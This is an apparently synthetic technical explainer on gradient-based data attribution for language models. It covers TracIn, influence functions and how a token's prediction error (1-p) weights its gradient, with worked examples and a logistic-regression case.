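# Prediction error as a token weight in gradient-based data attribution for language models

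## How gradients are used to trace a model's output to its training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. For a language model, the examples are texts, and the output might be a correct answer, an invented fact or an insult. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, lists practical uses of these estimates for developers, including filtering toxic training examples and tracing factual claims to their evidence.

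A trained model contains no index of its sources. Its parameters are a very long list of numbers, and each training text has shifted most of them by a tiny amount. Attribution methods for large models mostly use the gradients that produce these shifts.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts them one at a time. At each step, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In a simplified example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

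The probabilities come from raw scores. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary the model's final layer computes a number $z_i$, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit would change nothing. "All" is a third more probable than "the" because its logit is about 0.29 higher.

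Training compares these probabilities with real text. The token that comes next in the text is the target token, so no one has to label the data. The probability the model assigns to that token is the target probability, $p$. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$. The loss at this position is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". It would be zero if $p$ were 1. A document's loss is usually the average loss over its tokens.

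The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up. Gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z;\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training text and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge corpus, consists of many such steps. In practice, each step uses a batch of texts, and most developers use AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

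### What would the model do without this text?

The model output whose training sources someone wants to find is the query. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the attribution question as a counterfactual: how would the prediction change if a given training example had been absent? Write $\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except the text $z$. The influence of $z$ on the query $q$ is then

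$$L(q;\theta_{-z}) - L(q;\theta)$$

The value is positive if the model is worse at producing the query without $z$, which means $z$ helped, and negative if $z$ made the model worse at producing it.

A value near zero can be misleading. If the corpus holds ten copies of the same article, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, although the ten together may have taught the model the fact in question. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) object to the counterfactual for this reason in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*.

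Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the direct way to measure influence as training one model for each training example, with that example left out. This works for a small regression but is impractical for a language model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, so leave-one-out would have taken 365 million pretraining runs, and they note that even one is expensive. One run per passage would not give a reliable measurement either, because the random seed alone can noticeably change an example's influence. Retraining on random subsets of the data takes fewer runs, but according to Jiao and colleagues it still takes hundreds, which limits it to small models.

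### The gradient dot product

Estimation starts from a much smaller question. Take the model as it stands and give it one training step on the text $z$. What happens to the loss on the query? For a short step, a first-order expansion gives the answer:

$$L(q;\theta - \eta\nabla L(z)) \approx L(q;\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

The change in the query's loss is approximately minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). This dot product is the simplest attribution score.

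Suppose a model has only two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 2), and the learning rate is 0.01. A text with gradient (2, 1) scores 4, the dot product of the two gradients, so a training step on it lowers the query's loss by about 0.04. A text with gradient (3, −1) scores only 1, even though its gradient is longer, because that gradient is nearly perpendicular to the query's. A text with gradient (−2, 0) scores −2, so a step on it makes the query less likely. Pruthi and colleagues call texts with positive scores proponents and texts with negative scores opponents.

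A text whose gradient has a very large norm can rank near the top for many unrelated queries. A common remedy is to divide each gradient by its norm, which turns the dot product into a cosine. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, does this so that long answers do not dominate, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Because a document's gradient is an average over its tokens, each of these dot products is a sum of contributions from individual tokens.

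Tracing outputs with gradients takes far less computation than retraining the model, because each training text needs only one gradient, which can be reused for every later query. Chang and colleagues used random projection to compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, then stored them all.

The approximation is quite good for a single training step, at least in a small network. Pruthi and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images on a classifier of handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978. This accuracy doesn't necessarily extend to a whole training run.

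### Adding up over training: TracIn

A dot product describes only one of the many thousands of steps in training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced, adds up the effects across steps. Its idealised form credits each training text with the net fall in the query's loss over the steps that use that text. If each step uses a single text, these credits sum exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

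Computing this exactly would mean replaying the whole run for each query. So the practical version replaces each fall with its first-order estimate, and replaces the full run with a handful of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved along the way:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q;\theta_i)$$

The sum runs over checkpoints $\theta_i$ and uses the learning rate at each one. The choice of checkpoints matters. On the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step sum better than the last checkpoint, because by the end the loss had flattened and its gradients were small.

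TracIn also measures something slightly different from the counterfactual effect of leaving a text out. It credits the text with what happened at the steps that used it, and ignores how later training would have made up for its absence. A more careful estimate follows the effect of the omission through all the later steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of this kind with the change in loss measured after leaving one example out of one update and rerunning the rest of training. Like TracIn, the estimator assumes plain gradient descent. On a GPT-2 model trained with AdamW, its ranking of examples had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.48 with the true ranking, depending on the learning rate. Rederiving the estimator for AdamW raised the correlation to between 0.73 and 0.84. The remaining error grew with the learning rate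 and the number of training steps left.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang took another route, from robust statistics. Assume that training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss. Now give one example slightly more weight, let the parameters settle at the new minimum, and ask how fast they move as the weight grows. Removing the example altogether amounts to lowering its weight by $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so the same rate of change yields an estimate for removal:

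$$L(q;\theta_{-z}) - L(q;\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

This is the influence function, up to conventions of sign and scale. It is a gradient dot product weighted by the inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without much increasing the loss on other training examples.

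For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody inverts it directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and breaks that layer's part of the matrix into small factors. The paper computes influence functions this way for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

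The derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum of the loss. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual effects of removing examples matched closely for a logistic regression, which has such a minimum. Large language models stop training well short of a minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions are a poor match for the original counterfactual in neural networks. They interpret the scores as more local estimates of where the parameters would go if the example got extra weight while a penalty held the model close to its present parameters and predictions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. A high score is therefore a hypothesis about a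 text's influence that still needs to be tested.

### Testing the scores by retrieval

One test of an attribution method is whether it can find texts that are known to teach a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call this task fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. To obtain the right answers, they looked for facts that a pretrained model could not produce, then fine-tuned the model on sentences that state them. When the model later produces one of these facts, the sentences stating it are the presumed source, and a good method should rank them above other training texts.

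Two common measures of how well a method finds the correct training texts are mean reciprocal rank and recall. Mean reciprocal rank averages the inverse of the first correct text's rank across queries, so ranks of 1 and 4 on two queries give (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. Recall is the share of the correct texts that appear among the top results. Both depend heavily on how many wrong texts, or distractors, are in the pool. Chang and colleagues ran the gradient-based method TRAK with 300 distractors per query and got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it fell to 0.001.

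The presumed source can also be wrong. For example, a model may have inferred that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence about Honolulu that the answer key does not list. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built a second dataset of made-up entities, which make such inferences impossible.

The usual baseline in these tests is BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. It treats a document as a bag of words and scores it by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents have their scores reduced. BM25 doesn't use the language model, so a gradient method that loses to it has done worse on that test than word matching, despite having access to a model with billions of parameters.

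In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and trails them on others, and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways for anyone to identify the cause. Shared wording is clearly part of the cause. Jiao and colleagues paraphrase some of their material to break the overlap between queries and sources.

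### Testing the scores by removal

The other kind of test checks the counterfactual by deleting the top-ranked texts, retraining the model, and measuring how much worse it does on the query. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this procedure as the ground-truth definition of influence. The test requires one retraining per set of deleted texts instead of one per text, which makes it practical for small models and for fine-tuning.

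Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the scores of single documents do not add up to the effect of a group of documents. They cite an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to look for the sources of toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made language modelling clearly worse.

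Retraining a model even once is impractical at full pretraining scale, so Chang and colleagues used a proxy that takes less compute, the tail-patch test. They gave the finished model a single training step on one retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. The test favors gradient methods because a gradient dot product at the final checkpoint closely approximates the effect of one more step.

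The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. In the same study, BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the study's own gradient method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer. Many of these influential passages did not contain the fact but reinforced the model's priors about common names or the type of relation involved. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more tokens.

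## How a token's prediction error sets the size of its gradient

A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, but the tokens don't contribute equally. Under cross-entropy, tokens that the model predicts badly have larger gradients than tokens it predicts well. This follows from a short calculation at the logits, and the result carries over to every parameter in the model.

### The gradient at the logits

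Call the target token $y$. Putting the softmax formula into the loss $-\log p$ gives

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising the target's logit lowers the first term at a rate of 1. Raising any logit $z_i$ increases the second term at the rate $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. Together:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

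The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, which is 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else. The prediction error, $e$, is the negative of this gradient, and training pushes the logits in the direction of $e$.

In the earlier example, the model gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the prediction error is (0.56, −0.33, −0.15, −0.08). Training then raises the logit of "all" and lowers the other three in proportion to their probabilities. If the text continues with "that", the error is (−0.44, −0.33, −0.15, 0.92). The target's entry, $1-p$, is the error size. It equals the total probability the model gave to the other tokens, so the entries always sum to zero.

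The error size also comes close to fixing the length of the whole vector. The squared length is $(1-p)^2$ plus the sum of the squared rival probabilities. Those rivals share a total of $1-p$ between them. Their squares add up to the least, $(1-p)^2/(V-1)$, when all $V-1$ rivals in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens are equally probable, and to the most, $(1-p)^2$, when a single rival has everything. Hence the bounds that Yu and colleagues derive:

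$$(1-p)\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{V-1}} \;\le\; \lVert e \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the square root on the left is about 1.00001, so the length is between 1 and 1.41 times the error size. The error is between 0.020 and 0.028 long for a token with $p = 0.98$, and between 0.90 and 1.27 long for a token with $p = 0.1$. The error is longest, close to $\sqrt{2}$, when the model puts nearly all the probability on one wrong token.

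The gradient behaves differently from the loss. When $p$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the error size only grows from 0.99 to 0.9999. As a weight, $1-p$ therefore barely distinguishes between very poor predictions, though it does distinguish between good ones. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the error ten times smaller.

### From the logits to the parameters

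The final layer multiplies the hidden state $h$, the vector the model has computed at this position, by a matrix $W$ with one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. So $z = Wh$, and the gradient for the matrix is an outer product:

$$\nabla_W L = -\,e\,h^{\top}$$

Each entry of the gradient matrix is the negative product of an entry of the error and an entry of the hidden state, and the matrix's norm is $\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert$. A training step adds $\eta(1-p)h$ to the target's row and subtracts $\eta p_i h$ from the row of every other token $i$. If the model predicts the target with $p = 0.98$, the target's row moves by 2% of $\eta h$.

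All earlier layers get their training signal through the hidden state, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_h L = -W^{\top} e = (1-p)\,(\bar w - w_y)$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the rivals' rows, with each rival counting according to its share of the remaining probability. Going further back, the chain rule multiplies this vector by more matrices. None of them depends on which token turns out to be the target. The gradient for any set of parameters is thus a linear image of the error, and it has the form

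$$\nabla_\theta L = (1-p)\,v$$

where $v$ is the gradient of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

The factor $1-p$ is exact in every layer, but the length of $v$ is harder to determine. Yu and colleagues show that it is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the most that the map between parameters and logits can stretch a vector, and note that a lower bound would need a further assumption about that map. The hidden-state formula suggests why. If the main rival's row in $W$ nearly equals the target's row, then $\bar w - w_y$ is nearly zero. Assuming that near-synonyms have similar rows, the gradient passed back is much smaller when a model splits its probability between "big" and "large" than when it splits it between "big" and "Tuesday", even if the error size is the same.

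*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption and concludes that the gradient with respect to each layer's output lies between two fixed multiples of $1-p$. But the proof also requires every layer to pass back at least some minimum fraction of any gradient it receives. A language model's output layer can't do this, because it maps an error with one entry per vocabulary token to a vector with one entry per hidden dimension. There are usually far fewer hidden dimensions than vocabulary tokens, so some nonzero errors would be mapped to zero. This problem affects only the lower bound. The upper bound still holds, and it is the one that limits the gradients of tokens the model predicts confidently.

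*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) splits the logit gradient into a part that the output layer passes back to the hidden state and a perpendicular part that it blocks. On 10,000 web documents, the blocked part had 95–99% of the full gradient's length in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. The part that passes therefore has 31% of the full length when the blocked part has 95%, and 14% when the blocked part has 99%. This is consistent with the reported cosine similarities between the full gradient and the part that passes, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

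Godey and Artzi consider this a flaw that slows training. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) accepts the geometry but disputes that the blocking is harmful, because the blocked part still trains the output layer. In a small model that reads text byte by byte, removing the blocked part from the output layer's update raised the validation loss from 2.26 to 2.89.

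For attribution, the geometry matters more than the dispute about harm, because many scores leave out the output layer. Grosse and colleagues, for example, use only the parameters of the feed-forward layers. Only the part of the error that passes back through the output layer affects such a score, and the size of that part can differ a lot between two tokens with equal error sizes.

### Confidence and gradient size in real models

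If the length of $v$ varied widely from token to token, it could obscure the effect of the factor $1-p$. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) checked how closely gradient size follows confidence in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Base during preference training. This training uses pairs of a better and a worse response and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. For individual tokens of both responses, the paper computed the length of the gradient of $\log p$, which equals the length of the cross-entropy gradient.

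In ten sampled sentences, most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones. Across training, a token's log-probability had a strong negative rank correlation with its gradient length, in both the better and the worse responses. Yoon and colleagues also split the tokens of each kind of response at the average probability, and those above it had clearly smaller gradients throughout training.

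A rank correlation shows that the order is right but not what shape the relation takes. Yang and colleagues sorted tokens into four groups by probability while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, and found that the size of the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$. Together, the two measurements suggest that differences in $v$ make the relation noisier but do not obscure it. Both come from fine-tuning, though, and neither covers the web text used in pretraining.

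Yoon and colleagues explain their correlation differently. They write the gradient's length as $\lVert\nabla p\rVert / p$ and use Shapley values, which divide credit among a calculation's inputs, to argue that the denominator accounts for most of the variation. This explanation is roundabout, because the numerator contains the factor $p(1-p)$ and dividing by $p$ leaves $1-p$, as the derivation from the softmax already shows.

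The two studies lead to nearly opposite advice for developers about confident tokens. Yoon and colleagues found that preference training on confident tokens alone brought no improvement, or even made the model worse, while training on the other tokens alone beat training on all of them. Their method, ConfPO, trains only on tokens whose probability is at or below the response's average. After a correction for answer length, Mistral-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters, won 28.9% of comparisons on an instruction-following benchmark when trained with ConfPO, 27.1% when trained on all tokens, and 23.3% when trained on the same share of tokens chosen at random. The gain therefore came from the choice of tokens and not from using fewer of them.

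Yang and colleagues want to keep updates on improbable tokens from disrupting confident ones. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more probable. Updating only the tokens with $p$ below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens with $p$ above 0.75 more than updating those confident tokens did. As a result, confident tokens whose probability should have risen did so slightly less than half the time. Damping the updates from improbable tokens and updating the two groups separately improved a smaller model's puzzle performance by up to 46.2%.

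So the same fact about gradients supports discarding confident tokens in one setting and protecting them in another. A large gradient means that a token has a strong effect on the parameters, but not necessarily a useful one.

The training method can also multiply the token's gradient by a factor of its own. In reinforcement learning, the model often takes several steps on answers it sampled earlier, and a safeguard called clipping drops tokens whose probability has since changed too much. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that improbable tokens dominate the update when the samples are recent, but that clipping removes so many of them as the samples get older that probable tokens come to dominate. Ordinary pretraining has no such factor, so the weight there is $1-p$.

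### Multiplying two tokens' gradients

An attribution score compares two gradients, so two errors enter it. Take a query of one token with error $e_q$ and hidden state $h_q$, and a training token with error $e_t$ and hidden state $h_t$. In the final layer, the dot product of their gradients factors:

$$\langle e_q h_q^{\top},\, e_t h_t^{\top}\rangle = (e_q\cdot e_t)\,(h_q\cdot h_t)$$

This follows from multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products. Each product contains one entry from each of the four vectors, so the total is a sum over rows times a sum over columns.

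The factor $h_q\cdot h_t$ measures how similar the model's hidden states were at the two predictions, and $e_q\cdot e_t$ measures how well the two corrections agree. Suppose both contexts produce the probabilities from the "So long and thanks for" example, and the query's target is "all". If the training token's target is also "all", $e_q\cdot e_t = 0.45$. If it is "that", the product is −0.19. When the hidden states are similar, learning "that" then takes probability away from "all", so the training text counts as an opponent.

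*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, uses the same factoring in every linear layer, with the layer's input in place of the hidden state and the gradient at the layer's output in place of the error. For two whole texts, the score becomes a sum over all pairs of positions, one from each text. The library can compute this sum without building the gradient matrices, which saves time and memory when texts are short and layers are wide.

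*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) similarly splits the effect of training on one example on the model's prediction for another into similarity, normalization and prediction gap, and treats the prediction gap as what drives the change. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the similarity stayed relatively stable during training. If language models behave the same way, a text's score changes between checkpoints mostly because the error changes.

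### How the weight reverses a ranking

Dividing each gradient by its error size leaves $v_q$ for the query and $v_t$ for the training token. Call their dot product the similarity, $s$. For the model as a whole, and not just its final layer, the score is then

$$(1-p_q)\,(1-p_t)\,s$$

Suppose the query is the token "Warsaw" as the answer to where Marie Curie was born. One training text states this fact. The model already knows it and gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98 there, and the similarity to the query is 1.0. Another text is a travel article in which "Warsaw" comes as a surprise, with a probability of 0.1. It has little to do with Curie, so the similarity is only 0.1. Leaving out the query's own error for the moment, the scores are:

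| Training token | Target probability | Error size | Similarity | Score with the weight | Score without the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" in the text on Curie | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| "Warsaw" in the travel article | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The travel article scores more than four times as high as the text that states the fact when the weight is included, but only a tenth as high without it. Because the error sizes differ by a factor of 45, the travel article would rank first with any similarity above 1/45, or about 0.022.

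The query's own error can't change this order. If the model answers "Warsaw" with a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.4, and both scores shrink to 40% of their original values, to 0.008 and 0.036. The error only affects comparisons between queries. A query the model answers confidently gets low scores throughout, so a fixed threshold for "influential" would mean different things for different queries.

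With a longer query, the query's errors do matter. Each of its tokens has its own error size and its own similarity to the training token, and the score is the sum

$$(1-p_t)\sum_k (1-p_k)\,s_k$$

over the query's tokens $k$. Say the query is "Warsaw, Poland", one training text resembles it only at "Warsaw" and another only at "Poland", and the two texts are otherwise equal. If the query's error size is 0.5 at "Warsaw" and 0.05 at "Poland", the text that resembles it at "Warsaw" scores ten times as high. Swap the two error sizes and the ranking flips. The score then mostly concerns whichever part of the answer the model found hard, which may not be the part that someone wants to trace.

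Replacing the dot product with a cosine removes the weight when the training text is a single token, because the cosine divides the gradient by its norm. In a document with many tokens, it divides all of their gradients by the same number, so a well-predicted token still counts for as little relative to a badly predicted one as it did under the dot product.

### Dividing a document's score among its tokens

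Researchers often want to know which words in a document produced its score. They can divide the score among the words in two ways, which give different results, and only one uses $1-p$ as the weight.

One way to divide a document's influence among its tokens is by target token. Each target token adds its own gradient to the document's, with its own factor $1-p_t$ in every layer. Grosse and colleagues define a target token's influence as the effect of deleting its term from the loss. Computing one gradient per token would take too long, so they move the parameters slightly in the curvature-corrected direction that makes the query more probable, and run the model on the whole document once before and once after the move. The tokens that become more probable have positive influence.

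The other way is to split the gradient by position, the place in the text where the model does its computing. A layer's gradient is a sum over positions, and each term is the outer product of the layer's input at that position and the gradient at its output. In the final layer, this is the same as splitting by target, because the logits at a position affect only the prediction of the next token. But in inner layers, attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones, so the gradient at a position contains errors from every later target whose prediction used that computation.

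In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the model may easily predict "was" after "Curie", so the error on that target is small. But the model has to use "Curie" to predict "Warsaw", and if it gets "Warsaw" wrong, much of that error flows back to the position of "Curie". Splitting the influence by target therefore assigns all of it to "Warsaw", while splitting it by position assigns a large share to "Curie". That share doesn't depend on how well the model predicted "was".

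The split by position is simpler, and Grosse and colleagues use it for most of their heat maps, with several caveats. If a model collects information at punctuation marks, the map may highlight a comma even though removing it would change little. The map also highlights the token before the one the model is learning to predict. In "President George Washington", for example, it often highlights "President", where the model predicts "George". Grosse and colleagues found the signs of individual tokens hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues also score tokens by position, and they too caution that a token's score does not measure the effect of deleting it.

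Grosse and colleagues compare the methods on a query that completes "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen". For their 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text is about hydrogen cars and contains the same statement. When they split the influence by target token, "hydrogen" has the most. They also tried splitting it by input token, which measures a token's effect on the predictions that follow it, and "water" came out highest. They were not satisfied with their definition of erasing an input, which sets the token's input vector to zero, but the contrast makes sense because the model learns to predict "hydrogen" when "water" comes earlier in the text.

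Liu and colleagues give examples of the split by position in Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model. One query ends by saying that a stingray called the plain maskray feeds on "caridean shrimp", and a training paragraph says its diet consists "predominantly of caridean shrimp". The plain gradient dot product ranks a fragment of "hunts", the token "mask" and two occurrences of "of" highest, and "shrimp" sixth. Two approximations of the influence function, K-FAC and EK-FAC, put the weight on "of caridean", the words just before "shrimp". In a paragraph on Michael Jordan's high school in Wilmington, the plain dot product ranks "in" first and "Wil", the first piece of the city's name, second. The model predicts "Wil" at the position of "in", so a reader who interprets the scores literally would attribute what the model learned about the city to the word "in".

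### The argument that confident tokens carry little influence

The derivation suggests a defence of the weight: if confident tokens barely move the model, a score that nearly ignores them is correct. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A training text changes the model only through the gradient steps that training takes on it.
2. The gradient of a text is an average with one term for each target token, and each term contains the factor $1-p$.
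3. For a confident token, $1-p$ is close to zero, so its term is close to zero in every layer.
4. Therefore a step on the text would be almost the same without the terms of its confident tokens.
5. Therefore confident tokens contributed little to what the model now outputs, and an attribution score should give them little weight.

The argument applies to tokens as prediction targets. A token the model predicts with high confidence can still matter a great deal as context for later tokens, as "Curie" does for the prediction of "Warsaw".

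The last inference is the weakest, because it extends a result about a single training step to the whole of training. A token's target probability changes as the model learns. Suppose the model assigned "Warsaw" a probability of 0.01 when it first trained on the text about Curie, and assigns it 0.98 at the final checkpoint. The token's weight has then fallen from 0.99 to 0.02. A score computed at the final checkpoint uses 0.02, which is right for the effect of one more step on the text but roughly fifty times too small for the step that taught the model the fact. Adding up scores over checkpoints, as TracIn does, helps only if one of the checkpoints comes from before the model learned the fact.

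Small terms can also add up. In the ranking example, one text on Curie scored 0.02 and the travel article 0.09, but five texts like the one on Curie together score 0.10. Large corpora repeat well-known facts far more than five times. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on a typical output is spread over many training sequences, so it is risky to dismiss a whole class of tokens because each one has little influence. The size of the sum depends on the directions of the gradients. If 2,500 tokens each have a gradient of length 0.02, the sum has length 50 when the gradients all point the same way and about 1 when their directions are unrelated. For tokens that express the same fact, the length is probably between these two values.

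The claim that a confident token's term is close to zero also assumes that nothing else in the gradient offsets the small factor. Hidden states vary in length, and so does the part of the error that passes through the output layer. Together, these other factors would have to be 45 times larger for a token with $p = 0.98$ than for one with $p = 0.1$ to make their gradients equal in size. The correlation that Yoon and colleagues measured suggests this is uncommon. Between tokens with $p = 0.98$ and $p = 0.95$, however, a factor of 2.5 is enough, so the hidden states may well determine which token has the larger gradient. In influence functions, the inverse curvature can also offset the small factor by lengthening a short gradient.

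## Logistic regression on handwritten digits: why badly predicted examples rank first

The factor $1-p$ also appears outside language models and deep networks. Koh and Liang found it in logistic regression, a single-layer model with two possible labels, whose full influence function can be written in one line.

### The factor that grows with the loss

Let $x$ be an image as a vector of pixel values, $y$ its label (+1 or −1), and $\theta$ the parameters, one per pixel. The model gives the correct label the probability

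$$p = \sigma(y\,\theta^{\top}x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The gradient of the loss $-\log p$ is $-(1-p)\,y\,x$, which is the image itself, with a sign and the error size in front. Putting the gradients of a query image $q$ and a training image $t$ into the influence function gives, up to the constant $1/n$,

$$y_q\,y_t\,(1-p_q)\,(1-p_t)\;x_q^{\top}H^{-1}x_t$$

A positive value means that the training image helps. The factor $1-p_t$ grows with the training loss, from 0.02 at a loss of 0.02 to 0.9 at a loss of 2.3. Koh and Liang take this to mean that "outliers can dominate the model parameters".

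To see how much the factor $1-p_t$ matters, they trained such a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They picked one test image of a 7 and scored the training images, first with the full formula and then with parts of it removed. Without $1-p_t$, many images whose full score was close to zero got high scores. Without $H^{-1}$, every 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values, and therefore the dot product of two images, are never negative. With the full formula, many 7s came out as harmful. Other test images gave similar results.

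This experiment compares scores against the full formula, so it shows that $1-p_t$ changes the scores a lot, but not that it makes them correct. The evidence that they are correct comes from Koh and Liang's retraining test on all ten digits, in which the predictions agreed well with the results of retraining. But they tested only the 500 images with the largest predicted influence, not those the formula scores near zero, which include the confidently predicted ones. This is a small concern for logistic regression, where the theory applies, but the theory doesn't give the same assurance for language models.

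The curvature matrix contains the model's confidence too:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ can cancel the error weight. Suppose a few images share a pattern of pixels that overlaps with no other image, and the model predicts all of them with the same high $p$. They contribute very little curvature, so $H^{-1}$ is large in their direction, and its factor of $1/(1-p)$ cancels the $1-p$ in the gradient. The cancellation stops when $p$ is so close to 1 that the regularization term, a constant usually added to the curvature, is larger than the images' contribution. A mislabeled 7's large error still counts in full, because thousands of ordinary 7s supply the curvature in its direction.

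### Residual and leverage

Statisticians have known a version of this product since the 1970s. In linear regression, an observation's residual $r$ is the gap between its value and the model's prediction, and its leverage $h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$ measures how unusual its inputs are among all the inputs $X$. Deleting the observation shifts the parameters by

$$-(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x\,\frac{r}{1-h}$$

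so it takes both to move the fit very far. A point at the far end of the scale that lies exactly on the line has no influence at all. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook case with both: the data follow $y = 2x$ except for one point at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$, where the line predicts 10. That one point turns the fitted line almost at right angles to the rest of the data.

In logistic regression, $1-p$ plays the role of the residual, and the image and $H^{-1}$ together determine the leverage. Unlike a residual, $1-p$ cannot exceed 1, so a misclassified digit outranks the others mainly because the others have very small errors.

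Leverage can also dominate the ranking. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission from a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, after deleting all but four of the children under ten. For a child the model misclassified, those four were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, presumably because almost no one else in the data shared the feature "child".

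### Good for finding wrong labels, poor as an explanation

The weight helps when the aim is to find mislabeled data. An example's influence on itself contains the error size squared, as $(1-p)^2\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x$, so mislabeled examples rank at the top. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not, and found the flipped labels faster by ranking on self-influence than on loss, which suggests that leverage also helps. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. TracIn ranked more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top fifth, while influence functions computed on the last layer ranked fewer than half of them there.

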